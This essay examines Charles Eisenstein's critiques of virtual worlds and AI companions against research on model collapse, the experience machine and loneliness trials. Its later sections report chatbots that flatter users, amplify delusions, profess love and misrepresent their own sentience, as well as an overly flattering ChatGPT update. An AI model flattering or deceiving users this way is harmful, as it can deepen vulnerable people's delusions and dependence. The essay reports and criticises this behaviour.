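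Eisenstein thought then that the programme would destroy itself, and he compared it to an addiction. Each dose of technology works but creates a new problem, which requires a larger dose. His example is the ring road around Washington, which relieved traffic until it attracted enough houses and cars to fill it. He called the end result "inescapable". He also predicted that life expectancy would stagnate and probably begin to fall within ten years. In the United States it did dip for several years in the mid-2010s, largely because of drug overdoses, but worldwide it rose by several years over roughly the same period.

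His reversal, which he told The Great Simplification was the biggest change in his beliefs in ten years, means he no longer accepts the ending of *The Ascent of Humanity*. He now expects people to keep finding cleverer ways round shortages and "new things to deplete", including human thought. While researching his book on climate, he concluded that the Earth could support perhaps 20 billion people living like traditional Bangladeshi villagers, but not 2 billion living like North Americans. He no longer takes such figures to mean that a halt is coming, but he still uses ecological limits to ask how people want to live.

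It is unclear how people would reject technological utopia together, because Eisenstein said in the same interview that the money system wouldn't necessarily change even if everyone understood it. Collapse still has a role in his account, because he hopes that in a crisis people may decline to rebuild a system they have stopped believing in, though they could also miss that opportunity.

### The metaverse and "reality privilege"

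In his essays on AI, Eisenstein criticizes digital immersion in general rather than any one product. The best-known attempt at full immersion is the metaverse, a shared, persistent virtual world in which people would work, trade and meet through avatars. Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook's parent company Meta in 2021 to pursue it. According to Patheos' *The Goal Is to Make the Metaverse our “Primary” Reality* (2022), he has suggested that the word describes not a place but the time when immersive digital worlds become people's main way of living.

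People have been slow to adopt the metaverse. Meta's metaverse division lost billions of dollars, and a virtual party that cost the European Union nearly 400,000 euros reportedly drew five guests, as The Hedgehog Review's *The Varieties of Travel Experience* (2024) recounts. Early in 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's jobs, began shifting its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, from headsets towards phones, and moved investment into AI glasses. This is a setback for headsets more than for life on screens, and it suggests that people can decline a virtual world without changing their philosophy.

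The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bluntly defends building such worlds anyway. In an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Meanings of the metaverse*, he argues that a small minority live in beautiful settings among fascinating people, and that this minority also does most of the worrying about too much time online. He calls their advantage "Reality Privilege". For everyone else, he says, the online world is, or soon will be, far richer than their physical surroundings. The American Conservative reports that he considers people who find this dystopian and want to improve reality first to be the privileged ones.

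This objection applies more strongly to Eisenstein than to most critics, since he recommends gardening, live theatre and handmade things. But he agrees with Andreessen that modern life is impoverished for most people. Andreessen treats the poverty of people's surroundings as a reason to build virtual worlds, while Eisenstein blames unfair distribution and would fix that. People who use a virtual world still have the same landlord, water supply and doctor. If they spend their evenings somewhere more pleasant, they may also push less for better housing.

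The philosopher David Chalmers argues more carefully in *Reality+* that "virtual reality is genuine reality," a line quoted in The Point's *the virtual condition*. He reasons that a virtual object is a pattern of data in a computer, and that this pattern exists and has effects. If physicists discovered that the universe was a simulation, we would conclude that tables are made of data, not that they had never existed. According to *Masters of the Metaverse*, he expects virtual worlds that people can't tell from the physical one within a century, and thinks that moving into one, like emigrating, will often be a reasonable choice.

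Chalmers holds that a conversation in a virtual room is a real conversation, but a virtual kitten isn't a real kitten. This distinction would be useful to Eisenstein, whose definition of the virtual, an appearance without the underlying reality, fits the kitten but not the conversation. Chalmers also mentions that disabled people and people in oppressed societies might find meaning in virtual worlds when the physical one is closed to them. *How the "virtually" in "Virtual Reality" gives away the game* (2021) objects to offering the oppressed this escape. A government that oppresses people in the physical world can also control the servers. The case of disabled people is much stronger, and Eisenstein's argument doesn't refute it.

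### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the standard thought experiment on virtual substitutes for real life. Scientists could attach you to a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, while you floated in a tank believing it was all happening. Nozick expected readers to refuse because they want to do things, not only experience doing them; to be a certain kind of person, which a body in a tank is not; and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

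Most people do refuse. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84 percent of participants turned the machine down, but some of their reasons had little to do with reality, such as fear that the machine would break. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard had asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When the life outside was that of a prisoner, 87 percent chose to stay. When he told them only that it was different from the life they knew, 46 percent stayed. If people refused the machine purely because they valued reality, nearly everyone should have left. Many seem to prefer the life they already have. Still, in the second case, slightly more than half were willing to exchange a familiar life for an unknown one because it was real, which a preference for the familiar can't explain.

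Chalmers can accept two of Nozick's three reasons, because in a shared virtual world people make real choices, act on them and meet others who respond. He and Eisenstein really disagree only about the third, the lack of contact with something nobody made. A virtual meadow may contain Eisenstein's friends, but any fireflies in it will be there because a designer wanted them. No experiment can settle whether that matters, but experiments can test his other claim, that people cut off from the physical world will eventually feel that something is missing, even if they can't say what. Eisenstein makes both claims in *Virtual Intelligence*. He happily calls it irrational to care about the difference between a thing and its perfect copy, then denies that the copy would stay convincing. If he is right that it wouldn't, he hardly needs to claim that the difference matters even when the copy is perfect.

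### Models trained on their own output

Eisenstein cites AI itself as evidence that a mind cut off from reality deteriorates. In *Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* he describes *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), in which Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on real pictures, used its output to train a successor, and repeated the process. When each generation learned only from synthetic images, faces developed strange artefacts and the pictures got worse or less varied. Keeping the original real pictures in the training data only delayed the decline, but adding enough new real ones each time prevented it. Eisenstein also cites a *New York Times* article in which handwritten digits had all blurred into the same blob after thirty rounds of such training.

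He sees the same process in language. People talk about sifting evidence without having used a sifter, and about a long row to hoe without having hoed one. He says these phrases recover their meaning when he works on his brother's farm. To remedy his own thinking, he goes outside and touches rock, which is like adding real pictures to the training set.

Later work was more encouraging about mixing real and synthetic data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two methods, one that replaces the old data with new model output in each generation and one that adds the new output to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error after *n* generations is the original error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds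 about 1.64. Experiments with language models and image generators showed a similar contrast. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Eisenstein's statement that mixing in old data only slows the decline is therefore true of the experiment he read about but too strong as a general rule. As an analogy, the research supports his case against a sealed world, such as Nozick's tank or an upload with only its own memories. It is much less relevant to a virtual world full of living people, who still eat, fall ill and quarrel with their families, and bring those experiences with them when they log in.

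## AI companions and the appearance of being understood

Unlike a meeting between two people in a virtual world, a conversation with an AI companion, a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, confidant, therapist or lover, has only one living person in it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

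Some users of AI companions say that no one has ever understood them so well. In the second part of *Virtual Intelligence*, Eisenstein replies that there is no one in these conversations who understands them, and he expects two kinds of harm to result.

The first danger is delusion. A human friend's body keeps supplying sensations and feelings from outside the conversation, and these can interrupt a false idea. A friend may admit that an argument for suicide sounds logical and still have a gut feeling that it's wrong. A chatbot's only new input is what the user types, and its makers have trained it to be agreeable, so it amplifies whatever the user brings.

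The second harm, which Eisenstein considers more certain, is deeper loneliness. Simulated understanding helps at first, but "sooner or later, the treachery is plain", and it does the most harm to people who were already lonely.

### The lover who felt nothing

Eisenstein asks readers to imagine a new lover who laughs and cries with them, says all the right things and celebrates their successes. Then they discover that he never felt any of the emotions he showed. He had studied what other people say at such moments and copied it. Eisenstein writes that such people exist and that we call them psychopaths. He adds that a large language model learns in exactly this way.

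The comparison shows how a discovery can spoil months that seemed happy at the time. But the lover deceived his partner, whereas most people who talk to a chatbot know from the start that it is software. The companies selling companions obscure that fact. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, quote an advertisement for the app Replika promising that it "genuinely cares about you". Someone who believed that has good reason to feel cheated, but a user who never believed it may be more like a reader who cries over a novel.

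### The sceptic's two questions

Eisenstein then imagines a philosopher who asks why it matters if someone fakes caring so well that you never find out. The philosopher also asks how you know that other people feel anything, since nobody can look into another mind.

He answers the first question by saying that caring about the difference is irrational: "I proclaim it gladly." What matters in a relationship, he says, can't be separated from it and reproduced elsewhere. Calling the preference irrational concedes more than he needs to. A father who wants his daughter to arrive safely wouldn't be satisfied by a forged message saying that she had. He wants it to be true, and that isn't irrational. Wanting a friend who really likes you is the same kind of wish, and it is one of the reasons people give for refusing Nozick's experience machine.

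Eisenstein doesn't really answer the second question. He says that anyone who thinks a robot could replace a human being is probably very lonely, which could be true without affecting the argument. A better reply is that other people have much the same nerves and brains as the person asking, so their tears probably have much the same cause. A chatbot's kind words are known to come from training on kind words, so they are poor evidence of feeling, though this doesn't prove that there is none. Eisenstein treats the matter as settled, whereas in 2023 David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under one in ten, and thought it would be considerably higher for their successors within a decade.

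In nine experiments published in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues showed people AI-written replies to emotional experiences and told some of them that a human had written the reply. Those people found it more empathic and supportive. Because the label caused the difference, the result supports Eisenstein's view that the source matters, but not his other claim that people can sense the source for themselves.

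### Whether people can tell

Eisenstein says that if a machine wrote his essays, readers would eventually feel that something was off. They might become suspicious or feel only a vague aversion. He reasons that the words of someone who feels things will eventually differ from a machine's.

This is false for conversations lasting a few minutes. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a chatbot at the same time, then picked which one they thought was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, participants picked it 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 percent of the time. Two years earlier, De Freitas and colleagues presented an older model as human, and only 37 percent of participants believed it.

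Practice seems to help people recognise AI writing. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people to sort 300 articles into human and AI writing. Those who seldom used chatbots did little better than guess. The majority verdict of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some had been reworded to avoid detection. This lends some support to Eisenstein's prediction about his own readers. But these experts relied mostly on overused words, stock phrasing and excessive tidiness, which developers can change, and the models they judged are now well out of date. The study also doesn't show that they were detecting an absence of feeling.

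The best evidence about what happens over weeks comes from the main experiment by Kirk and colleagues, who adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The feeling of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the eager ones. But people grew sadder about saying goodbye, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

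That is close to what Eisenstein describes, a substitute that people want more even as it satisfies them less. But the decline was small and gradual, and everyone knew they were talking to a machine, so it looks more like people losing interest than discovering a betrayal.

### Words without a body

Eisenstein thinks understanding begins in the body, so he expects an AI companion's fake understanding to show. People learn words partly from how others use them, as a language model does, but they have also felt tired, angry or happy, and have touched rough and smooth things. Even a metaphor such as "a rough trip" draws partly on that experience. Because most people share such experiences, speech can create empathy between them. He calls sensory experience "the core of intelligence" and says AI has only the outer shell.

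Eisenstein knows that this is disputed. Post-structuralist philosophers held that words get their meaning from their differences from other words rather than from a stable world outside language. He admits that if they were right, people and machines use language in much the same way, and virtual intelligence is real intelligence.

Eisenstein grants that AI equals or exceeds people in many areas and often surpasses him in clarity, precision and organization, so good performance can't refute him. He denies that it has any inner experience of understanding. But this makes "the core of intelligence" a strange phrase for that experience. If a system can reason better than a person without the core, then the core isn't needed for much of what people usually mean by intelligence, though it may still be needed for sympathy.

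There is some evidence that experience affects how words are used. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and AI ratings of about 4,400 words. The models matched people well on qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, less well on how it looks or smells, and worst on how people use their bodies to interact with it. Models trained on pictures as well as text matched people better on the visual ratings.

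However, sensory experience of a thing isn't always necessary for understanding it. People blind from birth know a great deal about colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind adults reason much as sighted people do about why two bananas share a colour and two cars may not. The blind adults learned much of this through language, though unlike a chatbot they have other senses.

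### Protein folding

Eisenstein uses protein folding as an example of a machine succeeding without understanding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which is very hard to predict from the chain. He writes that AI searches for patterns linking a new chain to proteins of known shape, with "nothing in its design encoding the basic physics".

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that made the breakthrough, works largely from patterns rather than simulating the folding atom by atom. One of its main clues comes from comparing related proteins across species. If two links in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. But AlphaFold 2, described in 2021, also has some physics and geometry built in. It gives the amino acids realistic bond lengths and angles, compares distances in threes because the sides of a triangle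 must fit together, and penalizes impossible bonds and overlapping atoms. A conventional physics program could then tidy up the result.

The example fits AlphaFold 3 better. Its designers removed much of this built-in geometry in 2024 and still improved the predictions, although the system sometimes produced overlapping atoms or a mirror image of the correct structure.

Eisenstein draws the wrong lesson from AlphaFold in any case. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 could tell realistic protein shapes from unrealistic ones without its evolutionary clues, which suggests that it had learned an approximation of the energies that hold a protein together. A system can learn some of the physics from patterns even if nobody programmed it in. Eisenstein says language models are the same because they contain no list of definitions or rules of grammar, but they too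 can learn some of these from patterns. None of this suggests that AlphaFold feels anything.

### Whether AI is only a calculator

"AI is not a person. It is a calculator," Eisenstein writes. In his essay on divination, however, he calls the software "a vehicle of consciousness" because he thinks other beings can speak through its random numbers. In his view, people who sense a mind in the chatbot are attributing it to the software rather than to the being speaking through it.

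He also describes a default voice, the conventional summary of all recorded human knowledge, which AI can produce without any spirit's help. So the AI is a "calculator" in most conversations, though nobody can be certain which ones are exceptions.

Eisenstein rules out such messages from a chatbot set always to choose the most likely word. He says this setting guarantees the same answer each time, but it doesn't. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost tied, that tiny difference can change which one the chatbot chooses. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) trace unpredictable output to this rounding and to the arbitrary order in which large systems carry out simultaneous calculations. A test of Eisenstein's theory that compared the two settings would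 also have to fix the order of the calculations.

### Drifting into delusion

The divination essay also complicates his warning about madness. When friends reported reaching "transdimensional entities" through ChatGPT, Eisenstein first thought that AI was causing psychotic breaks. He still thinks so, but believes something else is happening too, and says the line between psychosis and awakening has always been blurred. He advises caution if a voice claims to be divine, flatters users, makes them feel superior or draws them away from the humble relationships of daily life. The advice is sensible, but someone in a delusion would struggle to apply it, and the theory gives that person a reason to believe the voice.

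*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who said chatbots had harmed them. In every case the chatbot had professed romantic love or close friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the study can't show how common such experiences are. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals to build a test of 677 conversation histories, and found that current chatbots still behave in the ways associated with these spirals.

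Eisenstein writes that "so many people" are having psychotic breaks but gives no number. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That came to more than half a million people, though many may have been ill already.

The studies support Eisenstein's description of the loop better than his explanation of it. He blames both the chatbot's lack of a body and its training to please, which call for different remedies. He concedes that cults go mad together even though their members all have bodies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which shows how much this behavior depends on training. A chatbot that firmly contradicted a user who claimed to command the angels would be a useful check on reality even without a body.

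### What companions do to loneliness

The early experiments went against Eisenstein. De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes with an AI companion, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the person. It didn't change significantly with YouTube, and rose for those who did nothing. The groups were small (54 people used the companion), but a later experiment with 1,381 people found a similar drop of 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a businesslike AI assistant. Feeling heard explained much of the difference. These users felt less lonely even though they knew their companion was an AI.

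The same researchers also followed people for a week. Loneliness fell after every daily session, but the gap between companion users and a group who only answered questions didn't widen over the seven days, so the relief didn't seem to accumulate.

The benefit mostly disappears in longer trials. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and whether the topics were personal. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started. Since people chose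 their own hours, this doesn't show that the extra time caused the loneliness.

A 2026 trial had the comparison groups this one lacked. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved people's mood but was no better than the journal for loneliness.

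Sam also expressed more empathy than the students, but the students had a chance to give empathy back only when they talked to each other. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that this chance may be what was missing with Sam. This suggestion matches Eisenstein's remark that people want "to need and be needed", and it explains the result without assuming that anyone had seen through a deception.

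The trials give little support to his prediction that companions make loneliness worse. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to psychological or social health after a month, but that isn't evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

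None of these trials gave a very isolated person a companion for a year, the case that worries Eisenstein most. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a study published in August 2026 found the lowest wellbeing among users who confided most in their companions, especially those with few people to talk to. Its lead researcher, Yutong Zhang, called such companionship a social snack, if not junk food, a comparison close to Eisenstein's ice cream. But low wellbeing may lead people to confide more, since people in distress have more to confide.

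### The case for artificial empathy

If AI companions do comfort people, it may be cruel to discourage their use. The psychologist Paul Bloom made this case with Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz in "In Praise of Empathic AI". Human empathy takes effort, they argued, so people ration it and give more of it to those who resemble them. A tired nurse may have none left by the end of a shift. An AI can express sympathy to anyone at any hour, and if this makes people feel better, the AI's lack of feeling is no reason to withhold that sympathy. The four also acknowledged serious risks.

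Eisenstein would reply that the comfort is false and won't last. But for someone with dementia or a few months to live, comfort that lasts an afternoon may be enough. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, told UBC Psychology that companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly.

Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, later raised a different worry, that someone whose AI companion is never bored may not learn when they are boring other people. Loneliness is unpleasant, "a little like a toothache of the soul" in a phrase Pereira (2025) quotes in *In the News*, and like a toothache it signals that something needs attention. It pushes people to call a friend, apologize or become better company.

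Bloom and Eisenstein are both uneasy about AI companions, but Bloom fears that they will relieve loneliness, while Eisenstein predicts that they won't. If companions deepen loneliness, they strengthen the signal that prompts people to look for each other. The trials point to something in between, in which a session eases loneliness for an evening but leaves the underlying loneliness unchanged. That could be enough to stop someone from phoning a friend. Eisenstein has his own version of Bloom's point. He told The Great Simplification that depression can be "a sign of health", because it means a person hasn't accepted a diminished life.

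### Symptom and cause

Eisenstein calls interactive AI, like social media, both a symptom and a cause of separation. A lonely person will naturally be drawn to a companion. The long-term surveys are consistent with this. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

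The best evidence that AI is a cause of loneliness comes from people who mostly don't use it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for a single day. Of these users, 84 percent used AI most often for productivity. Those blocked for two weeks became less lonely than the others by a tenth of a standard deviation and saw more people in person. The difference persisted two weeks after the block ended among the 442 who answered a final survey. The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

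The assistants in that trial took over small favours that people used to ask of each other, and nobody had to believe that the machine cared. Eisenstein describes the same process in childcare and insurance, and it applies to his own use of AI too. He doesn't let AI write his essays, because he wants readers to hear from someone who has feelings like theirs. But he does ask it to comment on ideas he is developing, which a friend could do more slowly, and he says it usually sees at once where he is going.
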